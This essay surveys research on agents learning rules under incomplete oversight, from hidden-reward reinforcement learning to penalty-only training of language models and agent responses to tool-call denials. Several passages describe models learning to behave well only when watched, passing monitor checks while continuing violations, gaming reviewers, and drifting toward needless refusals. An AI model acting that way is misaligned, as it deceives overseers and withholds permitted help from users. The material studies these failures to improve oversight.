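A table of average rewards is useful only if the agent has visited the places where it can see rewards. Many exploration methods rely on optimism, meaning that the agent assumes untried options are good until experience shows otherwise. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this fails when rewards can be hidden. In its example, an agent stands in a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. It can see what a coin is worth only after pushing a button, which reduces its total reward. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are excellent and collects the nearer one. It sees no reward, so nothing corrects its optimism, and it collects the same coin again. It never pushes the button because it expects that to do nothing but lower its reward.

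The proposed solution is to make exploration independent of estimated reward. At each step t, the agent finds the combination of state and action that it has tried the fewest times, N. If log(t)/N is above a threshold, the agent makes that combination its target and heads for it. Otherwise, it takes the action that currently looks best. With a threshold of 1, the agent aims to have tried every combination about 9 times by step 10,000 and 14 times by step one million, so it spends a shrinking share of its time exploring. To reach its targets, it learns a separate set of values for how quickly each action leads to each target. The agent can always tell whether it has reached a target, so hidden rewards don't interfere with this learning.

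The test environments were small grids with a coin worth 1 and distracting coins worth 0.1. Some also had toxic clouds or a current that pushed the agent back. Five monitors hid the rewards in different ways:

- One hid each nonzero reward half the time.
- One showed the reward if the agent paid 0.2 to ask.
- One had a button that turned monitoring on, at 0.2 per step.
- One had several experts, only one of whom was available at any time.
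- One required a correct sequence of costly requests.

The researchers compared the method with five others, including optimism and occasional random actions, and ran each 100 times. Only their method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every environment and monitor. Even the monitor that hid rewards at random made the other methods settle on worse policies.

The method would be hard to accept in an office, because the agent has to try every action repeatedly, including those it already believes are terrible. In the simulation, that means walking into a cloud worth −10. A purchasing agent would have to place orders it was nearly certain were forbidden. Apple tasting uses fewer trials when violations are more serious, but this method does not.

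### Rewards that nobody will ever see

Some rewards stay hidden however long the agent explores, as in the subscription game with a blind spot. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore aim for the policy that does best in the worst world consistent with everything the agent can observe. In their illustration, one path leads to gold, a second to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never see the result of taking the third. Their agent takes the gold, even when the third path leads to the treasure.

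Pessimism alone would bring back the apple-tasting problem, because the agent would never try the actions that could prove it wrong. The algorithm therefore alternates between episodes in which the agent pursues the best worst-case policy and episodes in which it tries only to observe rewards it has never seen. The exploratory episodes become rarer over time.

During these observation episodes, the agent keeps an upper limit on the chance that an action will ever reveal its reward. After n attempts without success, the limit is

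1 − e^(−β/n),

where β sets how confident the agent wants to be. With β = 3, which corresponds to about 95% confidence, the limit is 26% after 10 attempts and 3% after 100. The agent gradually loses interest in rewards that seem to be permanently hidden, and it goes on assuming the worst about them.

One test used a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and some cells that carried a −10 penalty the agent never saw. The new algorithm learned to avoid those cells and reach the treasure, even when the monitor, while switched on, showed rewards only 5% of the time. The 2024 exploration method kept walking into them because it started with random guesses about their value and never received feedback to correct them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would also have learned to avoid the cells eventually if its first guesses had been pessimistic. On the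 earlier paper's 48 benchmark tasks, the new algorithm did better on 43 and about equally well on the other 5.

Their guaranteed limit on the number of steps the agent spends following a noticeably worse policy is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero chance that the monitor reveals a reward, so it is 20 times higher when that chance is 5% than when it is 100%. In the 5% case, an agent that knew in advance how the monitor worked needed about 30% fewer steps to find the best policy. Telling an agent when and how often it is monitored therefore speeds up learning as well as preventing misreadings.

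Worst-case reasoning can also make an agent useless. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, exempts some file edits from review. If a worst-case reasoner had no other evidence about those edits, it would assume the maximum penalty for each one and refuse to do the job, unless the designers told it that the exemption was deliberate.

### Generalising to places nobody watches

An agent can avoid much of this caution if it recognises unmonitored cases as similar to monitored ones. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) replaced the table of average rewards with a neural network, which can predict rewards for situations it has never seen. Their simulated robot looked after eight plants in a room of 100 cells, which had more than 10²¹ possible states, too many for a table. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for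 overwatering or 0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

In the first test, the robot could see its reward for a penalty of 0.2. With the reward-predicting network, it came close to the best possible score and soon stopped asking. The two simpler methods failed again, but with their habits swapped compared with the nine-cell grid. The robot that counted hidden rewards as zero asked for monitoring all the time, and the one that skipped updates asked only when watering plants. Which bad habit a method produces seems to depend on the task.

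In a second test, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. The network learned only from that half, but its prediction errors were nearly the same on both sides, with a ratio of 1.004, and the robot using it watered plants in both halves. The robot that counted hidden rewards as zero watered only the plants in the monitored half and often spilled water on the floor. It had in effect learned to work carefully only where its rewards were visible.

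This task is unsolvable by the definitions in the 2024 paper, because nothing the robot observes rules out a world in which plants on the right should stay dry. The network succeeded because it treated plants on both sides the same way, which happened to be correct in this room.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put four cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one cost 1 point. The robot's input clearly distinguished cacti from other plants, but it watered them about as often. It had never seen a penalty for watering a cactus and had often seen a reward for watering something similar. (The paper reports that the network's error was about two billion times higher in the unmonitored half than in the monitored half. That ratio is unstable because the error on the monitored side was almost zero, and it varied between runs by far more than its own size.)

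If a monitor flags a purchasing agent for buying duplicate software licences directly from the publisher, the agent can reasonably infer that buying duplicates from a reseller is also forbidden, even if the monitor never checks that reseller. But if the company also bans foreign resellers for tax reasons, and the monitor has never flagged such a purchase, the agent will treat those resellers like any other seller.

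In a final experiment, the researchers tried to make the robot cautious about unfamiliar plants. They trained 500 networks from different random starting points. The networks' reward predictions mostly agreed for familiar plants but often differed for new ones. At each stage of planning, the cautious method drew 10 networks at random and used only the lowest predicted reward, or the average of the lowest five.

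| Waterings per episode | Single network | Average of the worst 5 of 10 | Worst 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar plants, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Familiar plants, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| The new type it watered most | 4.01 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The single network watered one new type of plant more often than the familiar plants in the monitored half. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that this type looked like an especially good plant because its numerical code was the exact opposite of a cactus's. The estimate of 4.01 is uncertain (95% interval 0.8 to 8), but both cautious methods cut the figure by about four-fifths and still watered familiar plants more often than the single network did.

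This seems a better default than assuming the worst about everything unmonitored, because it limits caution to cases where the evidence is thin. But it depends on the networks disagreeing. If all 500 had made the same wrong generalisation about cacti, the robot would have watered cacti even when following the most pessimistic network. The experiment also measured only how reluctant the robot was to water new plants, and some new things are harmless.

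### People who know the rule and learn the risk

The agents described so far have to learn what the rule is. A burglar already knows that burglary is illegal, so getting away with it gives no reason to think otherwise. But the burglar can learn from it how often burglaries are detected.

Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence among Serious Juvenile Offenders*, measured this kind of learning by repeatedly interviewing young people in Philadelphia and Phoenix who had committed serious offences. For someone who committed one crime, being arrested raised their perceived chance of being caught by 6.3% compared with not being arrested. An arrest for an aggressive crime also raised the perceived risk of being caught for crimes committed for money, though perhaps by less. More experienced offenders changed their estimates less.

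Bayes' rule predicts that each new outcome will change people's estimate of the risk of arrest less as they gain experience. Suppose someone estimates that risk as the share of their past crimes that led to arrest. After ten crimes, the estimate will be 10 percentage points higher if the tenth led to arrest than if it didn't. After 100 crimes, the hundredth makes a difference of only one point. By the same logic, an agent should react strongly to its first few flags but barely react to another once it has a long record, unless it has reason to think that the monitor has changed.

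Deterrence works on people who treat the law as a price, as long as their estimate of d is high enough. It would also have stopped the agent that bought the $550 chair if the reviewer had checked more than a quarter of its orders. In both cases, though, compliance depends on enforcement. An agent that has learned the rule itself can apply it where d is zero, as the robot did in the right half of the room.

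### Learning from penalties on others

An agent can also learn a rule by watching what happens to others. *A Learning Agent That Acquires Social Norms from Public Sanctions in Decentralized Multi-Agent Settings* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments with simulated agents, done before language-model agents were common. Each agent saw every punishment that any member of its group imposed, and used this record to train a classifier that sorted behaviour into approved and disapproved. The agents also had a built-in motive to punish what the group disapproved of. Shared norms emerged, and under some conditions they helped the group cooperate. Public sanctions partly fill the gap in feedback that apple tasting leaves, because an agent can learn that an action is forbidden without trying it. A company could do the same by giving all its purchasing agents one shared record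 of flags and the reasons for them.

In *Silly Rules Improve the Capacity of Agents to Learn Stable Enforcement and Compliance Behaviors* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated agents that gathered berries. One kind was poisonous, but the harm came so late that agents had trouble connecting it to the berry. When other agents punished them for eating it, they learned sooner to avoid it. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, helped agents learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, mainly in the middle of training. Mostly the same researchers reported the effect again in *Spurious Normativity Enhances Learning of Compliance and Enforcement Behavior in Artificial Agents* (2022).

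The harmless taboo gave agents more practice at enforcement, but they couldn't learn from punishment alone which berry was dangerous. A purchasing agent likewise can't tell from flags whether a rule prevents fraud or is left over from an old supplier contract. The reason for the rule matters when the agent has to guess how far it extends.

These agents punished and complied because the designers had assigned points to doing so. Köster and Leibo, who both worked on the berry experiments, now question this whole approach in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026). They and their colleagues argue that small changes in the point values can change the results dramatically, and that modellers rarely have good grounds for choosing those values. In their alternative, people act by completing familiar patterns, in effect asking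 what someone like them does in a situation like this one. The theory models each person as having something like a language model trained on the surrounding culture.

On this account, an agent may avoid charging a family holiday to the company card even if it has never received or predicted a penalty for doing so, because the text it learned from contains many employees who don't do such things. The argument is theoretical, and Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives also affect behaviour, but it weakens the assumption that everything an agent knows about a rule must come from rewards.

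### Whether an agent has any reason to care

A sceptic could object that monitored decision processes solve the problem only by stipulating that the hidden penalty counts. An agent that maximises reward can respond only to rewards it receives, the sceptic would argue, so it has no reason to avoid a penalty that never arrives.

Parisi and colleagues define success as the total true reward, seen or unseen, so mathematically an unobserved penalty still counts. Saying otherwise confuses the standard for judging a policy with the signal that produces it. An agent can score well by its own count and still fail by that standard, just as a student who never sees the marked exam can still fail it. The definition doesn't say that any particular agent will try to succeed.

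The objection is largely right as a claim about training. A training algorithm adjusts an agent using the numbers it is given. If the developer enters zero whenever oversight reports nothing, undetected violations won't count in training, even if the definition of success includes the hidden penalty. The agents were maximising reward in all the experiments, but in those that worked, the unseen penalty influenced the agent because the designers inserted a predicted penalty wherever the real one was missing.

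A developer can do the same with a purchasing agent by training a predictor on a random sample of audited orders and using it to score the rest. The predictor has to be right about orders nobody audits, which is again the problem of the cacti.

The simulations also had an advantage that a language-model agent lacks, because their reward predictor took only the environment as input, so its predictions couldn't depend on whether the monitor was on. Parisi and colleagues point out that if a designer merged the environment and the monitor into one description, the agent would learn that a spill is bad whether or not the owner is home only if it were built to generalise in just the right way. A language model receives everything in a single context, including any signs of whether someone is checking. If penalties during training arrive only when those signs are present, the rules "avoid this purchase"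 and "avoid this purchase when someone is checking" fit the data equally well. Developers have found that models trained against a monitor can learn to pass its checks while continuing the behaviour it was meant to stop.

How a model generalises therefore determines which of the two lessons it learns, and the designer can influence this. If the designer audits orders at random, and nothing in the context shows in advance which ones will be audited, the penalty does not depend on visible signs of checking. Scoring unaudited orders with a predictor that is given information about the purchase but not the monitor has a similar effect. Neither method guarantees that the model will learn the rule, but both stop the training data from rewarding it for learning only where the rule is enforced.

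## Training language models on penalties alone

A developer can train a model using only the actions that a monitor flags. The algorithm lowers the probability of each flagged action and makes no update after any other. Researchers have tested this method on language models, mostly by penalizing wrong answers to math problems instead of violations. It can work about as well as training on both right and wrong answers, but partly for reasons that don't apply when a monitor is judging conduct.

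### Where the probability goes

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a score called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If training lowers the probability of one answer, the total probability of the others must rise. For simplicity, this example treats each whole answer as a single choice. Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2, and a checker rejects A. Deleting A and rescaling the rest would give B 0.6 and C 0.4. B and C keep their original 3-to-2 ratio because the rejection carries no information about either of them.

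A real training step does something a little different. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive its direction. If π is an answer's probability before the step, the logits change in proportion to

−π(y) × (1 − π(y)) for the penalised answer y, and
+π(y) × π(v) for every other answer v.

In the example, the logit changes are proportional to −0.25 for A, +0.15 for B and +0.10 for C. B's logit rises more than C's, so B's lead grows. In a small first step, B gains about 66% of the probability that A loses and C gains about 34%, instead of 60% and 40%. If the checker keeps rejecting only A, the difference compounds, and by the time A has fallen to 1%, B is at about 82% and C at about 17%.

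Penalising an answer that already has a low probability can, more oddly, make other answers less likely too. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%, and training penalises one of the last two. By the same formula, for every point of probability the penalised answer loses, the 20% answer loses about 0.8 points and the other 5% answer about 0.3. The 70% answer gains everything the other three lose. Ren and Sutherland named this the *squeezing effect*, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in a bare classifier, so it isn't specific to language models. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that raising the top answer's logit is the most efficient way to reduce the penalised answer's probability, and adds that a badly placed penalty can also change the model's answers to other prompts. Rewarding a preferred answer in the same step as the penalty can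 help, and *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) proves that in a simple linear model the preferred answer then never loses probability.

The formula also makes the push very weak when the model is nearly certain. At a probability of 0.99, the push is about a twenty-fifth as strong as at 0.5. Zhu and colleagues consider this an advantage, since wrong answers are full of ordinary grammar that the model shouldn't unlearn. For a rule of conduct it could be a drawback, because the violations a model commits almost every time would be the slowest to change.

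### Penalties on wrong mathematics

Zhu and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 training problems in the standard MATH dataset. Each model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a checker scored correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1. One version of the training updated the model only on correct answers, and another only on wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms that use both kinds of answer.

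They measured *Pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent:

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
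| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

The model trained only on its mistakes came within a point of PPO and GRPO on first attempts at MATH, and it still solved as many problems in 256 attempts as it had before training. The contrast was clearest with the model trained only on correct answers, which solved fewer MATH problems in 256 attempts than it had before training. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the differences there are too small to mean much.

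Penalties alone can train a language model because the probabilities of a right answer and a wrong one sum to one. Making right answers more likely is therefore the same objective as making wrong answers less likely, when averaged over everything the model might write. The two methods differ in practice because training uses only a few sampled answers. Rewarding the correct answers in the sample makes all other answers less likely, including correct ones that weren't sampled, whereas penalizing the sampled mistakes spreads their lost probability across the remaining answers, which preserves more variety.

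This probably also explains an apparent conflict with *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, training a 32-billion-parameter model on correct answers alone produced about 80% of the total gain, and adding wrong answers produced the other 20%. If either half of the data can supply most of the improvement, whichever half is added second will seem to add little.

Later work supports the basic result, with limits. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a baseline that emphasizes wrong answers. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it got 48.6% of first attempts right, against 48.7% for GRPO, and its coverage over many attempts was slightly better, at 77.4% against 76.6%. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), training on correct answers alone made a half-billion-parameter model collapse within 20 steps.

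But when Zhu and colleagues trained on penalties alone, performance dropped noticeably after hundreds of steps. The problem went away when they also rewarded correct answers at a tenth of the strength, and this mixture matched or beat PPO and GRPO on most of their measures. Wang and colleagues offer a mechanism for such declines. Once a valid line of reasoning becomes rare, the model stops sampling it, so training can't restore it, and penalties on other lines of reasoning shift probability to the ones the model already favours. This narrowing would lose a good deal, because in 1,000 MATH problems the model's likeliest next token matched the reference solution only 84% of the time, while one of its top eight did 97% of the time.

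How well penalties work also depends on what the model could do before training. *ExPO* (2025) argues that negative updates alone are ineffective unless the model already gives correct outputs a high probability. Zhu and colleagues' results with Qwen3-4B fit this, because the model already had the skill. They trained it with its reasoning mode off, and penalties raised its first-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, about what it scores with the mode on.

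### An anchor to the old model

Zhu and colleagues got better results without a constraint keeping the model close to its starting point. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* that their method collapsed without such a constraint. The results differ because Zhu and colleagues' penalty pushes an answer down less as it becomes rare, while Abdolmaleki and colleagues' penalty lowers the logarithm of the answer's probability, which can fall without limit.

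Their method starts from a target. Take a *reference model*, a saved copy from before the current round of training, and remove the rejected part of its distribution. For the three answers, that gives the 0.6 and 0.4 from before. To move towards the target, training maximises

−(average log-probability of rejected answers) − β × KL(reference, model).

The *KL divergence* is zero when the model's probabilities match the reference model's and grows as they move apart. β sets how strongly the objective keeps the model close to the reference. In the example, β = 2 produces exactly 0.6 and 0.4. At β = 4, this constraint is too strong, and A keeps a third of the probability. Below 2, the objective has no maximum, because the model can always score higher by making A rarer. Answers in a neural network share weights, so lowering A's probability without limit is likely to damage good answers too.

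The experimental results are consistent with this. On simulated control tasks such as making a humanoid walk, learning from rejections alone needed β above 1, while learning from acceptances alone worked at any setting. The small language model Gemma 2B also learned from rejections alone when the anchor was strong enough, though it learned faster from both signals. A simulated robot learned to stack objects from 140,000 recorded episodes, many of them bad. Imitating all of them earned a reward of 24. Adding a signal for good actions in part of the data raised this only to 26, but adding a signal for bad ones raised it to 77, and using both gave 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make the effect strong.

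The rejections in the Gemma experiment carried more information than a monitor's flags usually do. For each prompt, a scoring model ranked four responses and the method rejected the bottom two, so any response that wasn't rejected was in the better half.

NFT reaches the same target by another route. Let r be the share of the model's answers to a question that are correct. The old model is then a mixture:

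old model = r × (its correct answers) + (1 − r) × (its wrong answers).

Anyone who knows the old model, the wrong answers and r can calculate the distribution of correct answers. In the example with A, B and C, r is 0.5 and the wrong answers are all A, so the correct answers are B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. Chen, Zheng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and model capacity, training on wrong answers alone leads to this distribution. In practice they trained on both correct and wrong answers, and found that penalising mistakes too aggressively made the model worse.

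The method is hard to apply to rejection-only oversight because it needs r, which the paper estimates by checking every answer. Suppose a monitor misses a fifth of the A answers at random. The developer would see flags on 40% of answers and take r to be 0.6, and the calculation would leave A with a probability of one in six. Bayes' rule gives the same probability that an unflagged action is a violation when half of all actions are violations and d is 0.8. The method therefore doesn't solve the problem of an unknown detection rate, and training puts the same error into the model's weights.

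### Near misses

Models can learn much more from some wrong answers than from others. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained one copy of a model on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. They then scored each option in a multiple-choice test by subtracting the second copy's log-probability from the first copy's. With Mistral-7B, training on correct answers alone raised accuracy from 60% to 66%, and subtracting the log-probabilities of the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81%. Most of that second gain came from increasing the number of wrong examples from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct examples added less than one.

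Plausible wrong answers helped most, such as "salt water" for a question asking which substance is a compound (the answer is table salt). Answers taken from other science questions helped less, and text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano", helped least, though even that raised accuracy to about 70%. A few hundred wrong answers can't contain much science, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge and needed help separating true answers from plausible wrong ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this finding by training a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

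The experiment differs from penalty training in that the second copy learned to imitate wrong answers, and the combined system can rank options but can't easily write text. Still, the lesson about near misses makes sense for rules too. The purchasing agent would learn far more about a $500 limit from a flag on a $510 chair than from a flag on a $5,000 one. Flags tend to be scarce near a limit, so an overseer who can choose examples should deliberately include some near misses.

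### The argument for prohibitions

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that results like these reflect a basic difference between two kinds of feedback. People choosing the better of two responses weigh accuracy, tone, length and much else, and the right weight for each depends on the others and on who is asking. No finite set of comparisons can capture this, so a model trained on comparisons picks up surface features that correlate with approval, such as agreeing with the user, and becomes sycophantic.

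Cheng describes prohibitions as discrete and finite, and says someone can check each one without knowing a person's full preferences. For example, a claim that Paris is the capital of Germany is wrong in every context. Each new prohibition only removes possible responses. Cheng argues that after enough prohibitions, almost any remaining response will be acceptable, because the model's general competence fills in the rest. Cheng compares this to Karl Popper's point that one counterexample refutes a general claim, while no number of confirming cases proves it. The paper contains no new experiments, and Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive feedback.

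The argument is strongest for fixed, checkable errors, but many real rules aren't like that. Prohibitions can depend on context as much as preferences do. Whether an agent may delete a folder can depend on what the user agreed to ten minutes earlier, and most of the auto-mode classifier's misses came from misjudging this kind of consent. Similarly, whether buying a software licence breaks a ban on duplicates depends on what other departments already own.

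Behavior that no prohibition rules out, even on a long list, isn't necessarily acceptable. Each flag can shrink the set of remaining behaviors while leaving in it every violation that the monitor can't detect. Popper's asymmetry, that observations can refute a universal claim but can't verify it, counts against relying on the absence of flags, since an untested claim hasn't survived any attempt to refute it.

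The mathematics results, which Cheng cites as support, are also weaker evidence than they appear, because their checker is a monitor with d = 1 and f = 0. Any answer it does not penalize is therefore correct.

### When the checker misses things

Suppose an agent buys a $900 desk with probability 0.5, a $550 desk with probability 0.3 and a $450 desk with probability 0.2, the same probabilities as A, B and C. The limit is $500, but someone has mistakenly set the monitor to flag only purchases above $600, so training penalises only the $900 desk. By the time the agent buys that desk only 1% of the time, it buys the $550 desk about 82% of the time. The share of purchases flagged has fallen from 50% to 1%, but the share that violate the limit has risen from 80% to about 83%.

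If the starting probabilities of the two cheaper desks are swapped, the monitor sends the same flags for the same reason, but violations fall from 70% to about 18%. Which desk replaces the $900 one depends on the model's earlier habits, and the overseer has no control over it. Rewarding every unflagged purchase wouldn't help, because on average that pushes the model in the same direction as the penalties do.

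Random misses do much less harm. If the monitor catches every kind of violation with the same probability d and flags every permitted choice with the same probability f, the average push is in the right direction, at d − f times its full strength. With d = 0.2 and no false alarms, training would be about five times slower.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test so far of training under an incomplete checker. Its checkers seldom or never reject a correct answer but accept many wrong ones. For programming problems, the checker ran only the public tests that come with each problem. For logic puzzles, it checked the format and a few constraints. For olympiad mathematics, the model looked for errors in its own work.

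Their method, NOPO, samples 16 answers per problem and penalises the rejected ones. It stops pushing on an answer once that answer is clearly rarer than in the reference model. It also multiplies each penalty by the share of the 16 answers that passed, so a problem with 4 passes gets a quarter of the full penalty and one with none gets no update. The reason is that if every attempt fails, penalties say what to avoid but give no hint of where to go. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, in per cent:

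| Task | Wrong answers the checker caught (d) | Passed answers that were wrong | Pass@16 untrained | Pass@16 with GRPO | Pass@16 with NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 91 | 21 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 50.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 89 | 24 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
| TACO | 88 | 65 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 19.5 |
| Logic puzzles | 35 | 73 | 71.3 | 74.4 | 79.4 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 13 | 46 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.3 |

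NOPO beat GRPO on every task here, even where most of the answers that passed were wrong. Its smallest gain came on the task where the checker caught only 13% of mistakes. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the checker caught 9% of mistakes on that task, and GRPO did slightly better. Plain penalties without the weighting did worse than NOPO, so even NOPO makes some use of the checker's silence, though only by counting how often it occurs.

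An agent that places an order usually does so once, so its first attempt matters more than its results over sixteen. On first attempts at CodeContests, GRPO raised accuracy from 25.0% to 37.2%, while NOPO, Xu and colleagues' method, reached only 26.9%. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's first attempts were slightly worse than the untrained model's. NOPO did better when the model could try many times, and after 512 attempts at CodeContests it had solved 67.0% of the problems, compared with 48.5% for GRPO. That helps when someone can test all 512 programs to find one that works. For conduct, the first action is usually the one that matters, and training with only penalties from an incomplete checker did little to improve first attempts.

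Written reasons could supply some of the direction that penalties lack. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, note that a single score can't distinguish a correct but redundant response from a compact one full of typos. They train a model on responses paired with comments on them, then ask it for a response that would earn a good comment. Unlike a bare penalty, a comment such as "over the limit, choose a cheaper desk" would point the agent to the $450 desk.

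### Needless refusals

If a developer penalises only harmful compliance, a model can avoid every penalty by refusing every request. Whether training produces such a model depends on how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. When the two look alike, penalising help with a harmful request also makes the model less likely to help with a harmless one. No later penalty corrects this, because the monitor doesn't flag refusals.

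False alarms also push steadily in the same direction. Suppose a developer used flags with auto mode's published rates, where d is about 0.83 and f about 0.004. For equally likely actions, the average push against helping with a permitted request would be about 200 times weaker than the push against a violation. But nothing would oppose this weaker push, so with enough training the model would drift towards refusing permitted requests too. This is the same ratchet that selective labels produce, but here it changes the model's weights and so affects every later task.

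A developer can't tell from the record of flags how far the drift has gone. To measure *over-refusal*, the developer has to give the model requests known to be harmless, including some that resemble harmful ones, and count the refusals. The developer should test the trained model rather than the monitor, because training against a monitor with few false alarms can still produce a model that refuses too much.

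An anchor to the reference model can slow the drift if the developer also applies it to harmless requests, but it preserves any needless refusals the reference model already made. Rewarding some good answers, as in Zhu and colleagues' mixture, encourages the model to help. A developer who wants to keep using only penalties can have reviewers read a random sample of refusals and penalise the needless ones.

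## What language-model agents do after a denial and under silence

Within a task, a denial can affect an agent's next action only through the text it adds to the agent's context. If the purchasing agent tries to order a $700 printer from a new supplier and reads only "denied", it might look for a cheaper printer, try an established supplier, ask the manager, drop the purchase or send the same order again. Several experiments from 2026 measured what agents do after a denial and whether giving a reason helps.

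### Denials with and without reasons

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes an access-control system that checks every tool call, meaning every request by an agent to use an outside program or service. A language model answers five set questions about the call, such as whether the user's request justifies the details of a payment. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision. When the system denies a call, it tells the agent which condition the call failed.

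To see how much this explanation mattered, Ma and colleagues chose 70 test cases that had led to denials and reran them with three kinds of response. In each case, the agent had a legitimate task, but an attacker had planted a conflicting instruction in the material it read.

| What the agent received after a blocked call | Completed the user's task (all 70 cases) | Completed the task (runs with a block) | Had at least two calls blocked (runs with a block) |
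|---|---|---|---|
| The reason | 60.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| "Tool call denied" | 52.9% | 32.5% | 70.0% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 34.9% | 76.7% |

Reasons seem to help, while a bare notice is hardly better than no message. But the test was small. Judging from the percentages, the system blocked a call in 40 of the runs with the bare notice and 43 of those with no message. With groups of about that size, the 17.5-point gain from adding a reason is less than two standard errors. The groups also contain different cases, because the system didn't block the agent in the same cases each time. Across all 70 cases, the agent completed 42 tasks with reasons, 37 with the bare notice and 35 with no message. Ma and colleagues tested only one model this way.

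A reason is also only as reliable as the monitor that gives it. Ma and colleagues sent 50 requests through the system 20 times each, and only 42% of them got the same verdict every time. The figure was 32% for a language model that gave its verdict directly. An agent that treats one denial from such a system as a permanent rule will sometimes give up a permitted action, which is how the ratchet described earlier begins.

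In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model did 278 simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, once with bare denials and once with denials that gave reasons. A program checked every call against formal rules, such as a requirement that the customer confirm an exchange before the agent makes it. Bare denials stated only that the call had not run, while denials with reasons named the broken rule and added a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

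| | Bare denials | Denials with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions the agent later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Most of the drop in blocked calls came from fewer repeats. The agents made 363 repeated attempts with bare denials and 193 with reasons (the first row minus the second). They also tried 94 fewer distinct forbidden actions, perhaps because the reason for one denial helped them avoid related mistakes.

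The increase in recovered actions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02, meaning that a difference this large would arise about 2% of the time if reasons had no effect). The gain in completed tasks could well be due to chance (p = 0.13). Four of the five models completed more tasks with reasons, by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points, but the largest model fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Reasons can't explain most of that fall, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that this model solved only with bare denials, it received no denials in the version with reasons. Random variation of that size could also have produced some of the other models' gains.

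Many denied actions ought to stay denied, so recovering from only 9% of denials is not necessarily a poor result. In 268 of the 1,702 blocked calls, the agent was trying to act on something that didn't belong to the customer, which no explanation could make permissible. The best response in those cases was to abandon the action, so the fall in repeated attempts may be a better sign of learning than the number of recoveries.

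OpenAI's Codex recovers more often in real use. Trębacz and colleagues report that it finds an acceptable way to continue after more than half of Auto-review's denials. Auto-review always gives a rationale, so there is no figure for denials without one to compare this with, and the recovery rate may be higher simply because programming tasks offer more alternatives. Auto-review also ends a run after repeated denials to make the agent less likely to game the reviewer.

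### Reasons that point to a permitted action

Flags alone can't show the agent that anything is permitted, but a reason given with a flag can. "Over the limit" only rules out some purchases, while "Over the limit, but $500 is fine" also includes an approval, so the agent would know it could buy the $450 chair.

Sankar and colleagues tested whether a program could find such alternatives automatically. Of 1,613 denials under their formal rules, 252 happened because the agent put a wrong value in the call. For 88 of those, the program found a small change and proved that the rules allowed the corrected call, typically in two milliseconds. Most corrections redirected a refund to the customer's original payment method.

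The agents never saw these corrections, because the program searched for them after the tasks ended. But in 22 of the 88 cases, the agent made the same correction itself, and it completed the task in 16 of those. It completed the task in only 7 of the other 66 cases. Agents that find the right correction may also be better at the rest of the task, so supplying it might help the others less than we would expect from these numbers.

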